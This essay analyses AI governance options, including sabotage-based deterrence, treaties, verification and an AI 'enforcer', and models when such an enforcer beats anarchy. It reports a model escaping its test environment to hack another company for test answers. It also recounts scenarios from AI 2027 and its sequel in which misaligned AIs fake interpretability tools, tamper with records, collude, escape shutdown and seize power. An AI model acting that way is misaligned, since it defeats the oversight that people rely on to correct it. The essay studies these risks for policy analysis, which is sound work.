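Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that developers in a race would have little time to get to know each new system, and that people could no longer understand its work. He points to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. The incident shows that a system can already get past its developers' controls, but it is weaker evidence that one would try to seize power, since the model apparently did this only to get a good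 score.

He and his colleagues have also run about 100 tabletop exercises, most of which begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. By the end, the players have usually put AI systems in charge of so much that misaligned ones could easily take over. We can learn from these exercises how people behave under competitive pressure, but not how likely a takeover is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned.

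### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will not let each other race unhindered. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which any nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation.

Suppose state A starts an AI project that could make it dominant. State B wants to stop the project, because B is in danger if A loses control of the AI and at A's mercy if A keeps control. B probably can stop it, because a large AI project is easy to damage. A knows this, so it has little reason to begin, or it lets B inspect the project to show that it is harmless.

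B would start with espionage to learn what to target. It could then turn to covert sabotage, for example by bribing an insider to tamper with the training data, or by interfering with the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's uranium enrichment. If covert methods failed, B could openly use cyberweapons against the data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants, then strike the data centres with missiles, and as a last resort threaten things unrelated to AI.

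A could not easily protect itself. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and B could sabotage the site before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not they recognise it.

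However, they don't expect it to maintain itself. States would need to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and keep large stocks of chips away from reckless governments. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. The AI would then be a verifier, and people would still decide how to respond to its reports.

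#### Is it stable?

An AI project that is about to become dangerous may look like any other, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A developer could train a superintelligence or run a chatbot in the same kind of building, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. If B waits for clear evidence, it may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it may start a conflict over a harmless project. The faster AI research goes, the less time B has to find out whether a project is dangerous.

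Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attacker can pass sabotage off as an ordinary fault. This makes sabotage tempting, but an attack won't deter a state that never realises it was attacked. A state whose training run fails because of an ordinary fault may also blame its rival and retaliate.

MAIM is least like nuclear deterrence when it comes to attacking first. Mutual assured destruction requires nobody to act as long as nobody else attacks, but under MAIM a state may have to strike first, in peacetime, at a nuclear power whose arsenal is intact. Katzke and Futerman count almost the same attacks among the main dangers of a race. Kokotajlo points out that many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and that Chinese missiles landing there could easily start a third world war.

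Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. A company can restore a damaged model from a backup, and its researchers keep their knowledge. B would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk escalation.

These objections don't show that MAIM would fail. Fear of sabotage could well make governments more cautious and more willing to accept inspectors, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. It is best seen as a dangerous way to gain time, and its outcome depends on what states negotiate meanwhile.

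### An agreement to stop: the MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe, published a draft treaty. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could still use existing AI.

The draft treaty would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough to forbid anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

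A limit on computing power alone would not restrain AI for long, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit five years from now would produce a model that takes 243 times as much computation to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years of progress at once.

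The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would police these restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each power would also check on the other independently. If a state cheated or refused to join, members would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting its project. Iklé's old worry that governments will not go through with punishment would still apply, because they would still be the ones responsible for it.

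Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise proposals to halt AI because such treaties lack verification, which is hardly true of this one. They also argue that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, such as hacking. The draft offers no good answer to this beyond the hope that leaders will come to fear superintelligence more than they want it.

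### An agreement to slow down: *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project, a US research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario of what its six authors think governments should do. In 2029 the United States and China declare their AI chips, pause new training and admit each other's inspectors. Research resumes in 2030, more slowly and in public, so that outsiders can see how companies train their models. In 2035 the two countries pause again, once AI matches top human experts, and use that AI for alignment research. They resume development toward superintelligence in 2040.

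The plan relies on finding nearly all the world's AI chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo puts about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters in large data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives 98.5 per cent as the share of existing chips that the two governments are expected to track down. According to Hamamoto, sales records in the scenario miss about 1 per cent of computing power, satellite images then reveal half of that, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. These figures come from the people who wrote the plan and from their model, not from an audit.

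Each government would regulate its own companies while the other watched. If the agreement collapsed, years of new construction would let both sides race much faster than before, so the plan makes that construction easy to destroy. Chips could require regular codes from the rival country to keep working. The authors also suggest that China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, so that each side could seize the other's without bombing its homeland. Staff would presumably destroy the chips to prevent their capture, which would also keep them from being used in a race.

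A change of government could still undo such a deal. Kokotajlo's team has played about ten exercises that begin with the two powers already interested in one, and these went much better on average than the others. In one that went badly, the two sides limited computing power without opening up their research. A few years later they had learned little about alignment, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

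Alexander doubts that the agreement could last much more than a decade or two. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once modest computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors will not be able to find them all.

*Plan A* proposes giving AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons in about 2040, once people are very certain that it is aligned. Elected leaders would still make everyday policy, but the AI could refuse an order to launch. The plan therefore delays an AI enforcer by about a decade instead of doing without one, and uses that time to remove the doubt about its alignment.

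#### What inspectors still lack

Inspectors need to find out whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one, without learning its owner's secrets. Alexander expects the necessary equipment to take one or two years to develop.

One method is to limit how fast data can move between racks of chips, because training requires racks to exchange enormous updates and answering users' questions does not. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model would take about a day. But some newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often, and by one rough calculation the limit would make them only about ten times slower. Inspectors could make such training harder by regularly wiping each rack's memory. In an early test by Amodo Design, a wipe took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes in place.

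IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to work on such problems. Scher and colleagues would start before better devices are available, by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. This is more intrusive but needs less new technology.

Political obstacles may prevent a human-run agreement from covering some activities. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify many kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A human-run agreement might therefore control the training of superintelligence but do nothing to limit an arms race in autonomous weapons.

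#### Would China cheat, and would either side sign?

Kokotajlo says that many people in policy and national security worry about a secret project, and his team planned for one from the start. In their version, the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million in early 2029. It makes progress, but Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement.

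Sceptics reply that a small project could reach superintelligence much sooner with a clever algorithm. Kokotajlo answers that an open race would then be even more frightening, because if a hidden cluster could get there in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months. This is a good argument for preferring the agreement to a race, but it offers little reassurance to a government that keeps its promises and then loses to a cheat. The plan's openness about research would also help the cheat. The plan is meant to limit this risk by relying more on bigger data centres, which governments can switch off, than on new algorithms, which they can't take back once a rival has them.

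Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that reaching a deal is harder than preventing cheating on it. Washington and Beijing may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, and better inspection equipment can't settle that dispute. *Plan A* gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

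Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China. He expects that China would then take the offer more seriously, and that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who borrow so much from them. He pictures ongoing cooperation rather than a treaty that leaders sign and then leave to run. In an excerpt that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) publish, he compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials worked together constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

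### Where diplomacy stands

Actual diplomacy is far more modest. The United States and China have had a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents since September 2026, and a statement followed in November that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. The dialogue and channel could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. They resemble the confidence-building steps Scher and colleagues would begin with, but they do not limit training runs or let inspectors into data centres.

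An enforcer that could use force on its own authority would be hard to reconcile with the November principle, but one that needed a human decision before each strike might be acceptable.

### Which baseline is likely?

Hendrycks and colleagues give no percentage for deterrence because they think it is already the default. Scher and colleagues give none for their treaty and say only that leaders might want it if they understood the danger. *AI 2040* gives odds for several American strategies. The table lists these odds alongside Lifland's estimates of the danger in each case, both as Hamamoto reports them.

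| American strategy | Authors' odds that it happens | Lifland's chance of a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 3–15% | 28% |
| Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| Regulate at home without a deal | 8–25% | 55% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

According to the summary of his interview, Kokotajlo is a little more hopeful and gives *Plan A* or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance. He and Greenblatt also disagree about its safety. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 per cent, and in 2025 Greenblatt put the takeover risk under a similar ten-year slowdown at 7 per cent. The 50 per cent in the table is for one-sided sabotage, so it is not an estimate for MAIM.

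Despite this uncertainty, a world without an AI enforcer need not be anarchic. By Lifland's estimates, an agreement that people verify and enforce would remove more than half the danger of a race. An AI enforcer that left a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe would be clearly better than the race but clearly worse than *Plan A*.

Supporters of an early enforcer can reply that, as *Plan A* itself acknowledges, its proposal will probably never happen. But an enforcer that rivals install together also needs a deal. The rivals would have to settle who keeps the lead, open their data centres to each other and trust the arrangement with their survival. Two governments that could manage all that could probably manage human inspectors too. Comparing a jointly built enforcer with an open race is therefore misleading, because it assumes the rivals can cooperate in one case and not in the other. The comparison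 is fairer when the obstacle to a deal is a commitment problem, since inspectors can report a broken promise but can't hold a much stronger state to it.

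## Why might a misaligned enforcer be worse than anarchy?

John Locke thought that people who escaped lawlessness by submitting to an absolute ruler had made a bad bargain. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he writes that such people take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The passage counters Hobbes's claim that almost any ruler is better than none, though it doesn't name him.

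Locke argues that government exists to give people in a dispute a neutral judge. An absolute monarch can judge disputes between subjects, but nobody can judge a dispute between a subject and the monarch. The two are therefore still in a state of nature, and the subject is worse off than before because he has given up his right to defend himself. Locke adds that peace among subjects is no sign of a ruler's goodwill, since a farmer, for his own profit, also stops his animals from hurting each other. Similarly, an AI enforcer could make two states keep their promises for years while having aims that neither would accept.

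Locke would also rather face the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men than that of one man who commands 100,000, because the commander's will may be no better than anyone else's and his force is 100,000 times greater. People who accept such a ruler, he writes, have "disarmed themselves, and armed him".

This comparison assumes that each man acting alone can do only limited harm. If every rival state could build an AI able to destroy all the others, the states would be about as dangerous as the enforcer. Locke also preferred government to anarchy, but he wanted one that had to obey its own laws and that the people could remove if it betrayed their trust. Applied to AI, his objection is to an enforcer that the states cannot dismiss, which a misaligned one might well become.

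### Rivals who can no longer resist

In anarchy, a state that attacks its neighbours meets resistance from whoever is still armed. But if an enforcer is strong enough to stop any state that might break the agreement, no state can stop the enforcer.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes one way to install an enforcer. The United States and China jointly design a treaty AI, then gradually replace their existing AI systems with it. If one side broke the deal when the changeover was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the treaty AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Once most of a country's chips run the treaty AI, the AI will also search for any data centres the country is hiding. *AI 2027* presents this as a way for two states to make a deal without trusting each other.

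But a state that wanted to resist a misaligned treaty AI would face the same difficulty, and its former rival could not help because it would be in the same position. The two governments could probably still switch the AI off together at 30 per cent, but probably not at 90 per cent. They would lose that ability somewhere in between, and they might not notice.

### One flaw acting everywhere

Suppose the world relies on ten AI systems, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a dangerous flaw. On average one system will be flawed, but the chance that more than half are flawed is only about 1 in 7,000. If a single system does all ten jobs, it is a single point of failure, and there is a one-in-ten chance that everything fails at once.

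Giving each state its own copy would protect against accidents such as a damaged chip, but it would not solve this problem, because identical copies have identical flaws. Two enforcers from different developers would be safer, but only to the extent that their training gave them different flaws.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could last, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that centralisation creates a single point of failure. They suggest having several AI systems interpret an institution's goals independently and settle disagreements before the institution acts. This would catch an error that only one interpreter made, but not one they all shared. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a hack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might cause trouble everywhere in a centralised one.

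Using separate systems also has a drawback, because it raises the chance that at least one is flawed. With ten systems, that chance is 65 per cent. If the sound systems can contain a flawed one, the result is frequent trouble but few disasters. If one flawed system is enough to destroy everybody, ten separate systems are much more dangerous than one. The objection to a single enforcer therefore depends on flawed systems being containable.

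### Control of the evidence

An enforcer collects the evidence of breaches, so it also controls much of the evidence that people would need to judge its conduct. If it reports a year without violations, a government that has dismissed its own inspectors cannot tell whether the report is true. A misaligned enforcer could also accuse a state that was about to expose it.

Locke observed that under an absolute monarch, even asking what protects people from the monarch counts as rebellion. A loyal enforcer might have to treat challenges to its power somewhat similarly, because a state that planned to cheat would probably start by trying to disable it. As with Goertzel's Nanny, resisting shutdown would not show that the machine was misaligned, and a misaligned one could always claim to be protecting the treaty.

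*AI 2027* gives two examples of how a machine might corrupt the checks on it. An American AI called Agent-5 builds a fake tool for examining the inner workings of AI systems. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. In another version of the story, American diplomats suspect that a Chinese AI is misaligned and supply tests for China to run on it. The AI passes, but it was in charge of security at the data centres where the tests took place. The diplomats point this out but fail to persuade the Chinese side.

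A competing state has a motive to expose a dangerous AI and may have its own AI to help. An enforcer that removes all competitors also gets rid of the people most likely to catch it lying.

### A mistake that may never end

People have usually been able to outlast bad governments. Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states to one world monarchy, even though independent states are prone to war. He expected such a monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" but eventually decay into anarchy.

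Finnveden and colleagues think that advanced AI could prevent this decay. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. This would be lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that nobody inside it can change. A strong AI enforcer would nearly fit that description. They also suggest that rivals could solve commitment problems by designing an AI around a compromise and arming it to uphold the deal. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but don't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

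They begin with the reasons governments have fallen in the past:

- Foreign powers defeated them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century, but an institution that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.
- Leaders grew old and died, and their successors had other ideas. Software does not age.
- New technology spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. An institution with an overwhelming lead could survive such changes or forbid the technology.
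- Soldiers and officials joined revolts or stood aside. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would do neither.

The institution would also have to preserve its goals exactly. Because later readers can reinterpret a written constitution, the institution could store a whole AI mind that understood the original intention and consult it about new cases. It could keep several copies and settle disagreements by majority vote. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a particular error, the majority of three copies will be wrong only about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 100 million. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

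Keeping the AI staff loyal is harder, because their values may change as they learn about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, or briefing several copies differently and comparing their answers. The institution could regularly reset ordinary AI workers to an earlier, well-tested state. It could also avoid any line of thought that kept changing the systems' values, even if that meant ending all progress in philosophy.

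Natural disasters would threaten an AI enforcer less than they threaten people. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption endangers civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines that run on nuclear power don't need crops. Rebels would have to destroy every copy of the enforcer while it was watching them. In 2022, chips that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. There weren't nearly enough chips to assign an AI guard to every person, but Finnveden and colleagues expect that a society with advanced AI could afford to do so.

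They consider the arguments about memory and survival solid, but are somewhat less certain about loyalty. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop nearly all change.

The argument for lock-in doesn't fully carry over to a misaligned enforcer. It assumes that somebody has learned how to give AI systems the goals they want, and it leaves open whether institutions would be stable after a takeover by misaligned AI. An enforcer that built a smarter successor would face the same alignment problem its makers failed to solve. It could avoid this by only copying itself, so permanent rule by a misaligned enforcer is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for lock-in by a well-aligned one.

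An aligned enforcer could cause a different kind of lock-in. If two frightened governments drafted a bad treaty in a hurry, an enforcer that reliably upheld it could preserve their mistakes for a very long time. This might happen gradually, because an institution that was secure for a few decades could use that time to secure itself for centuries, so there might never be an obvious last chance to object.

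### Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that secretly works against its makers. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. By 2028 Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. The two AIs want somewhat different things but agree to support each other against humans.

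Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries arm themselves with missile interceptors and swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace them with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposed to want America and China to flourish. International monitors watch as each country installs it.

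Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs themselves. It inherits their goals and has no rival. For a while nobody can tell whose goals it has, because most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people trust the machine more with every peaceful week. It can wait because its chance of success improves as it gains power. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

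Joint design is supposed to keep the machine from favouring either side. In this story it fails because both governments leave the design to AI systems that have a common interest of their own. Installing the machine under international monitoring doesn't help, since the monitors can confirm that both sides are running the agreed AI but not that it has the goals they think it has.

However, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that people had probably lost any plausible chance of controlling their future by the end of 2027, more than a year before the deal. Without Consensus-1, misaligned AIs would still have had great influence over both militaries. The story is therefore a stronger warning against letting unverified AI systems design an enforcer than against enforcers in general.

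*AI 2027* has another ending in which the American developers slow down and build an aligned AI, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned, and secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The AIs again design a Consensus-1, which enforces both this bargain and a "decoy" peace treaty for the public. Around 2030, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government. Consensus-1 serves the Americans well, but from Beijing's perspective it was misaligned from the start.

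### Consensus-1 in the 2026 sequel

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a similar world, but with more American companies close to the lead. Agent-4 also has a chance to fight back when people try to shut it down.

After evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and grows more confident that Agent-4 is not. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3, so the results are unclear to human scientists. They still conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down. The scientists could reach that conclusion partly because they had a second AI to test Agent-4.

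By then Agent-4 has helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it soon escapes to computers around the world. In November 2027 it posts its weights online so that anyone with enough chips can run it. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. Washington offers countries access to Elara-3 and a share of its computing power if they agree to inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4.

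Agent-4 then makes itself needed by secretly helping hackers, terrorists and organised criminals. Governments that use it for policing and cyberdefence see a sharp fall in crime. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, also spread anti-American stories online. As war seems more likely, many governments let Agent-4 choose targets for their drones and cruise missiles. It hides backdoors in the military software of governments that don't.

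Even after all this, the two AIs give themselves only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and most of that depends on turning people against each other. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. The AIs decide that they probably can't provoke a big enough war, and offer Elara-3 a deal instead.

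The three AIs plan to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 is to get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which agrees. The AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce a public treaty on AI and, in secret, the division of space. Governments first switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and AI development resumes under a speed limit.

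The public treaty holds, and life on Earth improves enormously. Most people's losses become clear only later. Authoritarian governments learn too late that the AIs have betrayed them, and they fall. Humanity settles space but can never have three-quarters of it. Many leaders had accepted Consensus-1 because they thought the treaty was much narrower than it was, the AIs were clever enough to trick them, and they saw few alternatives to war.

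I don't think this version of Consensus-1 is clearly worse than anarchy.

Humans keep Earth, and the likely alternative was a world war. A leader who cared mainly about people now alive might well sign again, while someone who cared greatly about the distant future would see an enormous loss. A misaligned enforcer could leave people with a quarter of space or kill nearly everyone, so any single estimate of how bad one would be leaves out much of this variation.

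These scenarios illustrate mechanisms, but they are not evidence of how often such things would happen, because their authors chose each step. The sequel's author thought the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, but followed the branch in which it holds, largely because that was easier to model. The sequel took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it served many nations. Both had problems, but the author could not say whether this reflected something about the real world or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo thought the events moved a bit too fast and ended a bit too well, though he said that similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises.

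### Manufactured danger

Supporters of an early enforcer argue that the world is too dangerous without one. In both the race ending and the sequel, misaligned AI systems create much of that danger and then help design the solution.

The sociologist Charles Tilly made a similar observation about governments in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). He describes a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. By his definition, a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own activities.

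If the threat is imaginary, governments can protect themselves by checking. American generals who doubted Agent-5's reports about Chinese weapons could have looked for evidence that hadn't passed through an AI. They would have had to do so early, because once both countries had armed, each had good reason to fear the other's drones, even if the AIs' original lies were exposed.

Agent-4's threats in the sequel are real. It has begun making dangerous viruses with terrorists, and the viruses would remain dangerous even if everyone knew who was behind them. The American government knows that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the crisis, and it still decides that a deal is its best option. That may be the right decision at the time, but if AI systems can expect governments to give in, they have more reason to create a crisis.

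A misaligned AI can skew the comparison between an enforcer and anarchy in its own favor by making the world more dangerous, which an aligned AI would not do. If the danger rises suddenly while states are negotiating over an enforcer, they will be more eager to have one, but they should also become more suspicious of the AI on offer. It would help to estimate the danger before a crisis begins, using people and records that the AI can't influence.

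### What supporters can reply

Supporters can point out that unregulated AI systems may be misaligned too. Finnveden and colleagues think that if companies keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems could well end up ruling the world. In that case, refusing an enforcer would not save anyone. This reply works well against the race ending of *AI 2027*, where misaligned systems already had the upper hand before Consensus-1 existed.

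This argument is weaker if misaligned systems exist but would probably lose. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had only a 10 per cent chance of taking over after months of hacking and deception. That figure is invented, but an enforcer really would be openly given much of the power that those AIs had to steal.

It is uncertain whether other AI systems could contain a misaligned one. According to the AI Futures Project scenario, having more leading companies raises both the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI. An aligned system has the advantage of making true claims about itself, and people may give it more computing power once they realise this. A misaligned system can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence, and it doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law. The scenario doesn't settle which advantages would matter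 more.

Supporters can also say that anarchy may end in one winner's permanent rule, since a state that won the AI race outright could lock in its power just as an enforcer could. Finnveden and colleagues add that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent arrangement, the world will eventually enter one. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, the world is more likely than not to have entered one after 69 years.

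A race could also end in permanent rule, but it might leave several powers standing for decades, giving people time to learn more about alignment. Installing a powerful AI enforcer would concentrate power immediately. A government that ruled forever could be terrible, but it would probably want at least some people to live, and a misaligned AI might not. Finnveden and colleagues also note that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over permanently. For example, an institution could be fixed in every respect except those that people can change by voting. This is a good reason to want an aligned enforcer, but it doesn't make a misaligned one less dangerous.

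The last reply is that an enforcer's mandate can be narrow. Locke's absolute monarch could interfere in anything, whereas a machine that enforced one treaty on AI training would have no authority over taxes, religion or ordinary crime. A narrow mandate makes an aligned enforcer much less intrusive, but a misaligned one might ignore it, as Consensus-1 shows. The states would therefore have to limit what the machine can physically do.

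Even a narrow AI treaty could help a misaligned enforcer stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues say that a dominant institution would have to stop anyone else from building an institution of similar strength in order to last. Enforcing a ban on training more capable AI would be almost exactly that job. If the states later discovered a flaw in the enforcer and wanted to build a better one, they might have to break their own treaty. They could exempt a joint project to build a replacement, but they would have to write in the exemption and keep the project out of the enforcer's reach from the beginning, before they had any particular reason to distrust it.

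## At what probability of misalignment do the two risks balance?

An AI enforcer could prevent a catastrophe or cause one, so the case for installing it depends partly on how likely it is to be misaligned. The two risks balance at a break-even probability, written p*. If the probability of misalignment is below p*, installing the enforcer lowers states' expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Above p*, states do better without an enforcer.

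Doctors use thresholds of this kind. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not. Above that probability the doctor should treat, even though some healthy patients will suffer side effects. States considering an enforcer face a similar choice, except that they are unsure about the treatment, because the enforcer may be misaligned.

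### The break-even formula

The model below is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- q is the chance of catastrophe without the enforcer.
- p is the chance that the enforcer is misaligned.
- c is the chance that a misaligned enforcer causes a catastrophe.
- k is how bad that catastrophe would be compared with the one the states risk without an enforcer. If it would be twice as bad, k is 2.
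- r is the chance of catastrophe that remains even under an aligned enforcer.

Count the catastrophe that the states risk without an enforcer as a loss of 1. Their expected loss is then q if they install nothing. If they install the enforcer, they face an expected loss of kc when it is misaligned and r when it is aligned. Installing it is better when

pkc + (1 − p)r < q.

As long as kc is greater than r, the two sides are equal at

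p* = (q − r) / (kc − r).

The numerator is the risk that an aligned enforcer removes, and the denominator is the extra loss if the enforcer is misaligned instead.

Suppose q is 0.20 and r is 0.05. If a misaligned enforcer would certainly cause a catastrophe as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, kc is 1 and p* is 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent. If the catastrophe would be twice as bad, p* falls to about 8 per cent. But if a misaligned enforcer would usually do no worse than favour one side, kc might be only 0.3. In that case p* rises to 60 per cent, so the states should accept an enforcer even if it is slightly more likely than not to be misaligned.

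The table gives p* for other values of q, keeping r at 0.05.

| Chance of catastrophe without the enforcer (q) | kc = 0.3 | kc = 1 | kc = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 60% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | Always install | 47% | 23% |
| 75% | Always install | 74% | 36% |

The choice of baseline can matter more than any disagreement between forecasters. Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 75 per cent in a race with almost no safety effort to 7 per cent under a ten-year slowdown. With kc at 1, an enforcer that replaced the race would be worth installing if its chance of misalignment were up to 74 per cent, but that chance would have to be below about 2 per cent if it replaced the slowdown.

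A weak enforcer has to be very trustworthy. If an aligned enforcer only cut the risk from 20 per cent to 15, p* would be about 6 per cent. If q is no greater than r, the enforcer never helps, however sure the states are of its loyalty. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reaches a similar conclusion about human institutions. It argues that empowering a global government to control dangerous technology would probably raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

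### If alignment is hard, racing is dangerous too

The enforcer and the AI systems in a race would probably come from similar training, so if alignment is hard, both are more dangerous. This correlation does not change the calculation above, because the states only need to compare the total chance of disaster with an enforcer to the total chance without one.

Suppose p is 10 per cent, and the race would end in catastrophe 65 per cent of the time if alignment is hard enough for the enforcer to be misaligned, and 15 per cent of the time otherwise. Then q is 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.20, as before. With kc at 1, installing the enforcer still gives an expected loss of 0.145.

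The correlation between p and q matters when the states revise p. Suppose a bad test result convinces them that alignment is harder than they thought, and they double p to 20 per cent. If they left q at 0.20, they would reject the enforcer, because p would be above the 16 per cent threshold. But the same result also makes the race look more dangerous, so q rises to 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.25. The enforcer's expected loss is now 0.24, which is still slightly better than having no enforcer. With the correlation included, the break-even point is about 22 per cent.

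So anyone who opposes an enforcer because alignment is nearly impossible should usually expect a race to be very dangerous too. This only partly helps the case for an enforcer. With kc at 1, q has to rise by 0.95 percentage points for every point added to p to keep the enforcer's advantage the same, but in this example it rises by only half a point. Some of the danger in a race comes from war, which could happen even if alignment were easy. And if the states raise p because they suspect a rival has sabotaged the enforcer, they may have no reason to raise q.

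### Waiting for a safer enforcer

The states could also keep working on the enforcer and install it later. Suppose kc is 1 and a year of research would cut p from 10 per cent to 5. Installing the enforcer now gives the states an 85.5 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Installing it in a year would give them a 90.25 per cent chance, but only if they survive the year. Waiting is therefore better if their chance of surviving the year is above 85.5/90.25, or about 94.7 per cent, which means a hazard rate below about 5.3 per cent a year.

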